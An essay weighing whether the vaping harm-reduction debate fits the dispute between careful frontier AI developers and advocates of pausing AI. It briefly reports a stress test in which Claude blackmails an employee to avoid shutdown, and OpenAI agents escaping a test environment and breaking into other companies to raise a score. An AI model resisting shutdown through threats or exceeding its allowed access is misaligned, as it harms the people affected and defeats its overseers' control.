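# Why the vaping dispute is a poor model for disputes over pausing AI

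## Harm reduction, abstinence and the comparison with AI

Harm reduction means lowering the damage that an activity does without requiring that the activity stop. Health workers first practised it with people who use drugs. It later became a long-running dispute in tobacco control, where some specialists want to offer smokers a less harmful nicotine product and others distrust any such product. People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also disagree with each other. Some think that safety-minded companies should carefully keep building the most capable systems, while others want the building to stop. Comparing the two disputes treats careful AI development as the equivalent of vaping and a pause as the equivalent of giving up nicotine.

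### From clean needles to nicotine

Harm reduction was practised decades before the phrase became popular. In 1926 Sir Humphrey Rolleston, president of Britain's Royal College of Physicians, proposed treating opium addiction with morphine or heroin, which *Accelerating harm reduction interventions to confront the HIV epidemic* counts among the first examples. The Amsterdam needle exchange of 1984, where people who injected drugs could swap used needles for sterile ones, is closer to what people now mean by the term. The city acted because of an outbreak of hepatitis B and pressure from an association of drug users known as the Junkies' Union. A large pharmacy in the centre had also stopped selling needles to drug users, as *Harm reduction in the USA* recounts, and when HIV testing began in 1985 it found the virus in more than 30% of the people who injected. The health department then quickly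 expanded the exchange. Russell Newcombe, a British researcher, helped to popularise the phrase "harm reduction" in a 1987 magazine article.

Needle exchanges work because infection spreads through shared equipment, not through the drug. Clean needles remove that danger but don't stop the drug use, which is also why people object to them. *Harm reduction workforce, behavioral health, and service delivery in the USA* reports that a main complaint in the United States has been that harm reduction condones illegal behaviour. Dutch policy, however, combined harm reduction with abstinence. According to *Full participation in harm reduction programmes is associated with decreased risk*, the Dutch still ultimately wanted people to stop using drugs, and tried to limit the damage until that was possible. Some of their methadone programmes tolerated continued drug use, while a stricter one was for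 clients who were ready to detoxify, and people could move between them.

Tobacco offers a similar opportunity for harm reduction, because smokers want nicotine but are mostly killed by other substances in the smoke. Michael Russell, a psychiatrist in London, concluded in 1971 that nicotine drives smoking, and later persuaded a drug company to make the first nicotine chewing gum, according to his obituary in *News analysis*. *Clinical study protocol on electronic cigarettes and nicotine pouches for smoking cessation* quotes Russell as saying that people smoke for the nicotine "but they die from the tar". Burning tobacco produces tar, carbon monoxide and many carcinogens. An electronic cigarette, or vape, heats a liquid containing nicotine without burning anything. Scienceline's *Vaping is less harmful than smoking, experts say* (2026) reports wide agreement that this makes vaping less harmful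 than smoking for people who already smoke, though specialists dispute by how much.

### The two camps

Supporters of tobacco harm reduction start with smokers who have tried to quit and failed. Conventional treatment asked these smokers to give up tobacco and nicotine together, which left them two choices, described in the 2006 review *Tobacco harm reduction* as "quit or die". Supporters assume, as *The electronic cigarette* explains, that some people will smoke whatever anyone does, so the only way to help them is to make their habit safer. They cite trials in which vapes helped more smokers quit than patches or gum did. They also question their opponents' honesty. Balfour and colleagues (2021) argue in *Balancing Consideration of the Risks and Benefits of E-Cigarettes* that American health bodies and news media have focused so heavily on risks to the young that most smokers now think vaping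 is at least as dangerous as smoking. In England, the share of smokers who believe vaping is less harmful fell from 44.4% in 2014 to 18.7% in 2025, according to research cited by Scienceline. David Abrams, a professor at New York University, told the magazine that the message to 13 million American smokers amounts to "either quit everything or die."

Sceptics worry first about people who do not yet smoke, and about the companies that want to sell to them. For much of the 2010s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) encouraged smokers to switch to vaping. Then vaping among adolescents rose by 78% between 2017 and 2018, and Mitch Zeller, an official sympathetic to harm reduction who ran the agency's tobacco centre, made cutting it a priority. Sceptics also have a historical reason for distrust. *Association of Electronic Cigarette Use With Smoking Habits* recalls that in the 1950s and 1960s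 health authorities told doctors to move their patients to filtered and low-tar cigarettes, which turned out not to reduce the risk. Simon Chapman, an Australian who edited a leading tobacco-control journal for 17 years, adds in *Should we believe Fiona Patten on vapes?* (2025) that smoking takes decades to kill, so nobody can yet know what vaping does over a lifetime. Chapman calls nicotine the cheese in the mousetrap, since few people would smoke without it. Australia has tighter rules on vapes than Britain or Canada but about the same proportion of smokers, which suggests to Chapman that a country can reduce smoking without a free market in vapes.

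Better data would narrow this dispute but not end it. In *Three Hidden Disagreements over E-Cigarettes*, Harvard, Winsberg and colleagues (2024) examine whether health services should urge smokers to switch to vaping. England does so through its "swap to stop" scheme, while the American Lung Association refuses to. The paper finds that the two sides disagree about method (some add up harms and benefits, others ask what a duty such as doing no harm requires), about which outcomes count, and about how much evidence is enough. Both sides think of themselves as cautious. One worries that promoting vapes might do harm, so it would restrict them and accept that some smokers will fail to quit as a result. The other worries that restricting vapes might do harm, so it would promote them and accept that some teenagers will start vaping. A trial of e-cigarettes cannot settle how to weigh these harms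 against each other, because that is a question of values.

### Is "abstinence" a fair word?

The abstinence position, strictly defined, is the view that the goal should be no use at all and that safer forms of use undermine it. The label comes mostly from its opponents. Filter's *Are We Seeing Early Signs of Common Ground in US Tobacco Control?* applies "abstinence-based" to groups such as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, and Filter's publisher has taken grants from the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which the cigarette maker Philip Morris International funded. Some people do seem to hold the position. *Electronic cigarettes have a potential for huge public health benefit* offers the hypothesis that certain activists would find nicotine abhorrent even if it did no physical harm. Auer, Tal and Baggio (2025), in *E-cigarettes for Smoking Cessation*, think that moral views of nicotine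 explain why clinical guideline writers hesitate over vapes. Both claims are guesses about opponents' motives by people who favour e-cigarettes, which makes them weaker evidence.

Many sceptics support measures that fit the label poorly. Nicotine gum and patches deliver nicotine without smoke, and mainstream tobacco control accepts them, though American labels long limited their use to 10 or 12 weeks. The British medicines regulator went further in 2010 and approved licensed nicotine for smokers who were unwilling or unable to quit, according to *The scientific foundation for tobacco harm reduction, 2006-2011*. Chapman objects to the word "prohibition" when any Australian pharmacy may sell vapes; by that reasoning, he writes, Australia prohibits thousands of prescription drugs. Thirteen researchers who wrote to the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2022 rejected the division into opponents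 and supporters. They thought most scientists would agree that vapes have a place for adult smokers who want to switch and that young people should avoid nicotine.

Weishaar, Ikegwuonu and colleagues (2019), in *E-Cigarettes*, found much the same in Scotland, where they analysed 90 submissions to policy consultations and 18 interviews. Health organisations believed they disagreed strongly, but they agreed about age limits on sales and, in part, about advertising. So only some sceptics hold the abstinence position. A larger group worries about who sells the product, to whom, and on what evidence. A comparison with AI that treats the sceptics simply as believers in abstinence oversimplifies the tobacco side.

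### The terms of the AI dispute

Frontier AI means the models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. In training, a computer adjusts an enormous number of numerical settings until the model does well on its data and tasks. Engineers don't write the resulting behaviour line by line, so developers have to test a new model to find out what it will do, and tests can miss some behaviours.

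Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, describes something close to it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In an essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he writes that AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years if progress continues at its current pace.

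Misalignment means that an AI system has goals or behaviour that its developers did not intend. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes an example from a stress test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude control of an email account at an invented company. The emails showed that Claude was about to be shut down, and that the one employee able to prevent this was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the employee cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic reported that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies also resorted to blackmail, and that Claude stopped doing so after the company made changes. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few options, so the test provides little evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

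Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors. The worry is that if each generation shortens the work on the next, people may have less and less time to test one system before a stronger one replaces it. AI already does some of this work. By the time of the CBS report in late 2025, Claude was helping to write 90% of Anthropic's code, although writing code under an engineer's direction does not yet amount to designing a successor.

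Careful builders think the risk from AI is grave but that safety-minded developers should still work at the frontier. Their argument relies on a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if a given person or company did not act. Pause advocates want frontier development to halt, by agreement or by law, for a set time or until someone can show that it is safe. In a unilateral pause, one developer or country stops while the others continue. In a coordinated pause, the leading developers or countries stop together, under terms that each can verify. Proposals vary widely in strength. According to Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked in March 2023 for a halt of at least six months, and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a pause was not enough and that governments should shut the work down.

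### The comparison and its conclusion

The comparison matches the parts of the two disputes as follows.

| In tobacco control | Supposed counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| The smoker | A society that will have advanced AI whatever anyone advises |
| The cigarette | Frontier AI from a reckless developer |
| The vape | Frontier AI from a careful developer |
| Abstinence | A pause or a prohibition |
| The regulator | Governments deciding what developers may build and release |
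| The tobacco and vaping industry | The AI companies, careful and reckless alike |

The argument for tobacco harm reduction is that smokers will go on using nicotine and a less harmful source of it exists, so anyone who blocks that source in the hope of a world without nicotine leaves smokers with cigarettes. *A fresh look at tobacco harm reduction* calls the nicotine-free world "just that—a dream". *Delphi consensus methodology to gauge expert perspectives on smoking prevention*, a study of expert opinion in Italy, suggests more gently that a commitment to complete abstinence may hide the value of intermediate solutions.

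If the same argument applied to AI, pause advocates would be sacrificing an achievable improvement for an unreachable ideal. On this view, somebody will build superintelligence, careful developers can build it with less risk, and stopping them leaves the work to people who care less. People do make the last step of this argument in debates about AI. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* lists it among the reasons people give for not trying to slow AI progress: criticism will mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, and "the reckless ones will get there first."

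The word "society" in the first row of the table hides a difference between the two cases. A smoker buys the cigarette, smokes it and falls ill, whereas in AI the party that decides to build, the customers who use the product and the people who would suffer from a disaster overlap only in part. The fourth row has a problem too. A pause until someone can show that a system is safe resembles a rule that a drug must pass its trials before pharmacies may stock it more than a vow never to touch nicotine, so "abstinence" may fit many pause advocates about as badly as it fits Chapman.

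### Who has compared AI with tobacco

Nobody appears to have defended the full comparison at length. The closest example is a dispute from November 2025, when Mozilla was considering an AI feature for its Firefox browser and many users were furious. Dash (2025) answered them in *I know you don’t want them to want AI, but…* with what amounts to a harm-reduction argument. Dash argued that hundreds of millions of people already use AI tools, that scolding them has failed, and that the only thing that will work is to "offer a better alternative" that protects their privacy. Dash cited Firefox as a precedent because, twenty years earlier, it had given ordinary people an alternative to an insecure browser full of pop-up advertisements.

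Chris Ferdinandi, who writes about web development, replied in *AI and cigarettes*, on the site Go Make Things, that Dash was in effect advocating "healthier cigarettes". Ferdinandi argues that laws against indoor smoking and limits on advertising had made cigarettes unfashionable, until vaping arrived as the safer choice and recruited people who would never have smoked, and that a safer AI inside Firefox would recruit newcomers in the same way. Some of this history is wrong. Ferdinandi suggests that vaping might be worse than smoking, but Balfour and colleagues report that the US National Academies judged it likely to be far less hazardous. Vaping also didn't bring cigarettes back among the young. Chapman's figures show that smoking among senior high-school students in the United States fell from 36.5% in 1997 to 1.9% in 2023. The worry about newcomers is still reasonable despite these errors.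 Dan (2025), a blogger who reposted the piece as *AI and cigarettes*, states it more carefully, saying that a less harmful option can wean people off a worse one but can also make a declining habit normal again.

Ferdinandi, the only writer who compared vaping directly with AI, took vaping as a warning against safer products, which is the opposite of the lesson drawn from the table. People's views of the tobacco dispute seem to determine which lesson they apply to AI, and that should make anyone less confident in applying either. The quarrel was also about a consumer feature that Mozilla could let people switch off (Dash asked for a button to do this), which is a very different issue from whether anyone should train a superintelligence.

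The Prospect essay does not discuss tobacco. It is about when professionals should refuse harmful work instead of doing it less harmfully, and its main example is prison architecture. If conscientious architects refuse to design cells for solitary confinement, less conscientious ones may do it. The American Institute of Architects nonetheless banned its members in 2020 from designing spaces for executions or prolonged solitary confinement. Chelsea Barabas, then a doctoral student at MIT, faced a similar choice over software that recommends which defendants to release before trial. Barabas's team gave up improving the software and built a tool that estimated the risk of a judge unlawfully depriving someone of liberty. The essay favours refusal in cases like these, but it is sceptical of calls for an AI pause. It suggests they may be partly marketing and may distract from the harm that existing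 systems do to poor and marginalised people. Someone can therefore favour refusal over harm reduction without advocating a pause.

Most other writers who bring up tobacco are thinking of how companies behave. In the CBS interview of November 2025, Amodei warned that AI firms that kept quiet about dangers could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew their products were harmful and did not say so. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, accuses AI companies of nearly the opposite. Cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and agreed to call for more research in order to cast doubt on harm that was already happening. AI executives, Kayser-Bril argues, advertise enormous future dangers, which make present harms such as discrimination and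 deepfakes look small and make the companies look like the only ones able to manage the technology. The essay shows that this talk could serve the companies' interests, but not that they adopted it for that reason, and Kayser-Bril doubts that AI executives held any secret meeting.

Others find the tobacco industry's old methods being used unchanged in AI policy. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* likens the use of weak evidence against AI safety measures to the research that tobacco companies paid for. TUN's *Study: Big AI Uses Big Tobacco Tactics to Shape Regulation* reports that researchers at four universities identified 27 patterns of corporate influence in 100 news articles about AI policy events between 2023 and 2025. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* mentions among these patterns officials who go on to work for the companies, and recommends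 the sort of binding rules on contact between government and industry that campaigners against tobacco sought. Mak (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its ‘Big Tobacco’ moment*, describes Florida's suit against OpenAI as an extension of the product-liability strategy that once hurt cigarette makers. These comparisons bear on how far to trust an AI company's account of itself, a concern familiar to sceptics about vaping. They don't settle whether a careful company at the frontier makes the world safer than a pause would.

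No school of thought defends the comparison, so it is best treated as a model to test. *Analogy bank for AI safety* asks what likening AI to cigarettes adds to saying directly that AI might do more harm than good. The vaping comparison could add more, because it comes with a worked argument about what happens when people hold out for the ideal. But that argument transfers only if AI resembles smoking in the respects the argument depends on. Four matter most: whether the people at risk have consented to it, whether anyone can test the safer alternative, whether the harm comes gradually or all at once, and whether rivals press ahead when one party stops.

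## The case for building AI carefully because others will build it

Careful builders mostly share the pause advocates' fear of AI. Where they differ is in a prediction about what everyone else will do. A one-sentence version of their argument appears in Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the document that sets out how the company wants its model to behave: if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less. Anthropic calls this "a calculated bet". Spelled out, the bet goes roughly like this:

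1. Powerful AI is coming, whatever any one careful company does.
2. The companies that might build it differ in how much care they take.
3. A careful company at the frontier can reduce the danger in ways that outsiders can't. It can study the most capable models, set norms that its rivals feel pressure to follow, and tell governments what the models can do.
4. This does more good than the company does harm by competing.
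5. So the careful company's presence lowers the total risk.

Short statements of the argument tend to skip the fourth step, which is probably the hardest to establish. A company can be more careful than all its rivals and still make things worse if competing with them makes everyone develop AI faster.

### Why the frontier, and why not stop

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to enforce a deal that they would have such strong economic and military reasons to break. He does think a smaller delay is possible, because democracies could deny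 autocracies the chips and chip-making equipment they need and use the few years gained to build more carefully.

Amodei claims here both that a single company's exit would change little and that no agreement among the main developers and countries could hold. These claims need separate evidence. Someone deciding whether a careful company should keep working today, with no agreement in place, needs only the first. A careful builder can consistently reject the second, which is the one that would rule out a coordinated pause.

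Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons for working at the frontier rather than behind it. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, so researchers can't study them in weaker ones. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train itself to follow written principles. Researchers also need to see how well their methods work as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only people working with them will be able to produce convincing evidence of the danger. Renting access to another company's model isn't enough, because much of the research involves retraining a model or examining its internal workings.

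Anthropic admitted in the same statement that this creates a difficult trade-off, since safety research might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. As precautions, it generally did not publish research that made models more capable, and after training the first version of Claude in spring 2022, it used the model for safety research before offering it to the public. Its strategy also depended on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. If that proves essentially impossible, Anthropic wrote, its job will be to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions can prevent anyone from building it. In a slightly less hopeless case, the answer could include halting AI progress while researchers work on safety. The company added that it should act as though it might be in one of these cases unless it has sufficient evidence otherwise.

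That position is more cautious than "someone will build it anyway" suggests. But Anthropic's 2023 statement doesn't specify what evidence would trigger the alarm, which makes the position harder to rely on. The statement also warns that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems already exist.

### Karnofsky's case for working inside

Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded and run the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. In an interview with Robert Wiblin that July, he rated humanity's handling of advanced AI close to 0 out of 10. He still thinks a competitive frontier company can reduce the risk in ways that others can't, and he described three of them.

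A careful AI company can try to invent safety measures cheap enough for other companies to adopt without falling behind. If a reputation for responsibility helps it recruit, its rivals have to compete on responsibility too, which Amodei calls a "race to the top." It can also publicly report how powerful models behave in tests and in use, whatever its competitors do.

Karnofsky also disagrees with people who think a careful company should just leave. He thinks too many of the people developing AI don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, so it is wrong to imagine that all the developers would like to slow down and are racing only because the others are. If Anthropic announced that it was dropping out, he says, its rivals would be delighted, since they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time hiring. He then considered what would happen if everyone in the world who shares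 his fears stayed away from AI companies. He told Wiblin that progress would slow a little, because fewer skilled people would be doing the work, but the remaining developers would take the investment and a lot of the talent. He would like AI to move more slowly, other things being equal, but still thinks this would be a bad trade.

Nobody has measured any of this. It is an informed guess by Karnofsky, who has a large stake in the answer. He is married to Anthropic's president and told Wiblin that he is "not exactly a neutral party". He also concedes that safety-minded people at the frontier make AI arrive somewhat sooner. A few years earlier, he had doubted that any company could both stay competitive and put safety first. He now thinks Anthropic is managing it, though he added that this may not last.

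### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith's account is especially useful for testing the argument, because he accepts most of what pause advocates say and still took a job at Anthropic. He had worked at Open Philanthropy for about seven years and led its research into how advanced AI might go wrong. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains why he left to help design Claude's character and the written specification of its behaviour.

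He thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" percentage chance of destroying the entire future of the human species. He says his new employer itself has a serious chance of causing or contributing to human extinction or a complete loss of human control. He also doesn't think any developer has an adequate plan. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find, which he summarises as either getting lucky or getting the AIs to solve the problem. The second option means relying on AIs that are not yet superintelligent, and that may be faulty or even working against their developers, to do a huge amount of safety research in a short time.

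It follows, for Carlsmith, that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify anyone's trying to build it. The only viable justification is that somebody else will develop it anyway. Even that can be a bad excuse, he notes, when what the speaker really wants is "to be part of the action". And there is a solution in principle, which is to restrain everyone until researchers understand far better how to do it safely. In a wiser and better coordinated world, he writes, no company now aiming at superintelligence would have permission to continue, Anthropic included. (He also objects to any private company's being able to impose such a risk on everybody.)

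Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he judges it "net positive in expectation", meaning that the good it might do outweighs the harm when he weights each by its likelihood. The good includes shared safety research on frontier models, demonstrations of alarming behaviour, and advocacy for regulation and for pauses of the right kind. When he imagines the present AI industry without Anthropic, he feels worse about it. But he adds that a fair test would have to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm.

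In a footnote, Carlsmith is wary of any story about Anthropic's good influence that relies on the company acting well when doing so would badly damage its business. Several of the good actions he lists could cause such damage. Publishing a safety technique costs the company fairly little, but calling for a halt while its own product is winning would cost it a great deal. If the company's value lies mostly in the actions that cost it little, the argument for its presence is more modest than it first appears.

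Carlsmith treats whether Anthropic should exist and whether he should work there as separate questions. His own work could do good even inside an organisation that did harm overall, so the first question doesn't settle the second for him. He also doesn't think Anthropic should shut down alone at present, because some of its competitors seem ready to press ahead whatever others do. He writes that there may come a time when it should drop out, and that he wishes he were more confident it would.

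One reader replied that the post fully justified *not* working at Anthropic, that Carlsmith had somehow concluded the opposite, and that he would do more good campaigning for an international treaty. Another answered that Carlsmith simply weighs the objections differently. The first reader has a point in that Carlsmith's only justification for building superintelligence would disappear if a credible coordinated pause became available. He seems to accept this. In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written while he was at Anthropic, he warns that assuming one's rivals will never cooperate can help make it true. He wants serious effort to go into restraint, but disagrees with advocates who would give up technical safety research for it, partly because a pause gives that research more time.

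### What this has in common with vaping

Much of this reasoning resembles the case for tobacco harm reduction. Both arguments expect the activity to continue, and both compare the safer option with what people would otherwise get rather than with an ideal. Both also hold that insisting on purity has drawbacks. Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety community have been "overly purist" about safety work that might also make AI more capable, and supporters of vaping make a similar complaint about doctors who will accept nothing short of giving up nicotine.

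Even the shared expectation rests on different evidence. Health workers have watched smokers try to quit and fail, so they know that many will go on smoking. The belief that AI development will continue is a forecast about a fairly small number of companies and governments that are watching one another and may change their plans.

Other premises have no counterpart in tobacco. A vape maker doesn't have to make cigarettes to learn how to leave out the smoke. Anthropic's reason for being at the frontier is that safety research requires the dangerous systems themselves, so a careful company has to build much the same kind of system as a reckless one. A smoker who switches to vaping is also better off whether or not anyone else switches, whereas a business that switches from a rival's model to Claude doesn't make the rival's next model any less dangerous. The careful company is supposed to reduce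 that danger by influencing competitors and governments, and trials of vapes provide no evidence about whether this works.

Karnofsky has an analogy that fits better. When Open Philanthropy took an interest in farm animals, many campaigners were urging people to become vegan and hoping for an eventual ban on factory farming. The organisation instead tried to improve conditions without expecting to make them good. It funded advocates who asked grocers and fast-food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. A handful of protesters was sometimes enough to get a pledge, because the change cost companies less than bad publicity would. Karnofsky told Wiblin that companies have since kept perhaps half of the pledges or more, and that the programme may be Open Philanthropy's most successful.

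This is harm reduction applied to companies, as is the careful builders' argument. But the advocates in the story were outsiders, and none of them had to run an egg farm. Karnofsky would reply that somebody first has to work out which safety measures are cheap, and that in AI this takes access to frontier models. That supports having some safety researchers inside frontier companies, but it is weaker support for starting another one. Karnofsky also says that getting the risk really low would take government rules that bind everyone.

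### Doubts about the builders

Since "light" cigarettes turned out to be no safer, many people in tobacco control have distrusted any industry that offers a safer version of its own product, and Anthropic faces similar suspicion. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company came out in favour of a conditional, multinational pause, about a week after confidentially filing for an initial public offering. Investors valued it at $965 billion at the time, and some observers wondered whether the warning was meant to generate excitement about the shares. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would hold back its competitors in the name of safety. Anthropic denies this.

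The timing shows that Anthropic could have had a commercial motive, but not that it acted on one, and the company had written about halting AI progress in 2023, long before the filing. But the proposal isn't strong evidence of sincerity either, because a company that supports a pause beginning only when rivals also agree gives up little until then.

Support for rules that would bind Anthropic is better evidence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for compulsory outside testing of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block models that failed. Amodei says Anthropic had previously asked only for transparency laws because the risks were still too unclear to write good rules. A cynic could answer that a company with a large safety staff would pass such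 tests more easily than its competitors. Still, the proposal would let the government block Anthropic's own releases, which is an odd request from a company that only wants to sell more.

The commercial pressure has grown since then. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion from a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Amodei said at the opening bell that an obsession with safety had been in the company's DNA from the start. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the filing identifies who may pause a release, and argues that investors should find out whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. Carlsmith's worry about expensive good behaviour now applies to a company with public shareholders, and only a costly delay to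 an important product would resolve it.

Individual employees have interests too. Carlsmith acknowledges that owning shares in an AI company could make him less willing to do things that would hurt its business. He intends to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value, but he accepts that some risk of bias remains. He also negotiated the freedom to write publicly about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there.

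A separate complaint is that Anthropic's leaders have retreated from what they once told people. Carlsmith finds at least some evidence that early investors believed the company had committed not to push the frontier, as it now plainly does. If it broke such a commitment, he says, people should trust its other safety promises less. In Anthropic's defence, he says that it made sacrifices to hold back in the past, so its reluctance was genuine, and that abandoning genuine reluctance is different from breaking a promise. The distinction is fair, but it offers little comfort to anyone who gave money or took a job because of that reluctance. He is blunter about the secret agreements that once stopped some departing staff from criticising the company. He calls them bad, and Anthropic has since dropped them. The company also gave up the central pledge of its safety policy in February 2026.

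Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, places Anthropic among technology companies whose founding ideals aged badly, such as Google with "don't be evil". Bau advises holding idealists to their ideals instead of being cynical about them. This works best when the ideal is specific, because outsiders can check whether a company delayed a named model much more easily than whether it was reluctant enough.

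Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped to create it. Many people from that movement nonetheless work there, which raises an objection that applies even if everyone is sincere. If one company employs a large share of the people who worry most about AI, they may start to think alike and become reluctant to criticise it in public. Governments, non-profit groups and other developers also go without their help, including the bodies that ought to be checking what the company does. Karnofsky agrees that not everyone concerned about safety should work at Anthropic, and thinks outside groups can do just as much good. Carlsmith says he is mostly "biting the bullet" on adding one more safety researcher to the concentration, because his particular job is better done there than anywhere else.

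## The case for a pause and the forms it takes

Pause advocates fear much the same thing as Carlsmith and Karnofsky, but they conclude that developers should stop, or at least that the world should be able to make them stop. They agree on little else. Some want governments to prohibit superintelligence today, while others only want someone to prepare the means for a slowdown that may never happen. The proposals are easier to compare by what each would halt, what would trigger the halt and what would end it.

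### From prohibition to preparation

The strictest of the well-known proposals is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, also wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot", an accident that frightens people without wiping them out.

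The drafters did not define superintelligence as precisely as a law would have to. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the institute, defends this choice in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. He thinks experts can settle the wording once there is the political will for a ban. One commenter, who seems to work at OpenAI, objected that nobody agrees on where superintelligence begins or how working on it differs from working on AI in general, and that a ban would push the work into secrecy. The objection about definitions is serious because nobody has built a superintelligence yet. A ban would in practice have to cover the steps towards it, and somebody would have to decide which training runs count.

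The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit group that has warned about superintelligence for many years, separates the ability to stop from the decision to stop. MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research, updated in April 2026, calls the ability an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions governments would need to shut down dangerous AI projects and check that nobody was running one elsewhere. MIRI thinks countries could agree to build this before they agree that they need it. An alarming accident might then persuade them to stop for a short time, and they could use the break to prepare a long moratorium that would still permit narrow AI for medicine and biology.

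MIRI compared this plan with an American race to superintelligence, light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. It found all three alternatives unacceptably dangerous. The ranking relies on MIRI's belief that building superintelligence soon would probably kill everyone, and a reader who put the chance at 10% might rank the options differently.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wants to pause the biggest AI training runs indefinitely, without waiting for an accident. He called for this at a conference in New York in November 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would be exempt. Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules, but he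 said that the companies had blocked those for years, so he now wants "a more blunt intervention".

A slowdown, by contrast, would let frontier work continue at a limited pace. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published the widely read 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, proposed that the world put off superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan calls for the United States and China to agree to a slowdown that each could verify. Companies in several countries would then scale up slowly and openly, sharing everything except their model weights, the numerical settings that make up a trained model. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's six authors, wants the final stretch to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

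In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on frontier developers to immediately set up a similar "pacing" framework by mutual agreement, and to keep cooperating until safety research has demonstrably overtaken capability development (New York State Assembly, 2026).

In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic argued only that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The company expects that it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Its reason was how much AI research AI now does. In one experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, two human researchers took about a week to close 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. A team of AI agents closed 97%. People had chosen the problem and written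 the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, so this is some way short of an AI designing its successor. Anthropic worries that rare misbehaviour in today's models could compound once models build their successors.

Anthropic acknowledged that a pause would be difficult. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check on the others, which is difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic also wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. It promised to work on these questions with others but did not propose answers.

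In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. A week after the disclosure, employees of competing AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi, who reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

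OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. By a rough count on the day it appeared, nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed it, as had about 3% of OpenAI's and about 2% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories were unusually senior.

| Proposal | What it would halt | What would set it off | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Nothing further; it should start now | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
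| MIRI's off switch and halt | Frontier development everywhere | An accident, or a decision not to wait for one | Enough understanding to build safely |
| Hendrycks's pause | The biggest training runs | Nothing further; it should start now | Not stated |
| AI Futures Project's slowdown | Rapid, secret scaling | A deal between the major powers | Superintelligence itself, in about 2040 |
| State legislators' framework | Racing between companies | Nothing further; it should start now | Safety research demonstrably ahead of the race |
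| Anthropic's conditional pause | Frontier development, for a time | Other developers verifiably doing the same | Left open |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Left open | Left open |

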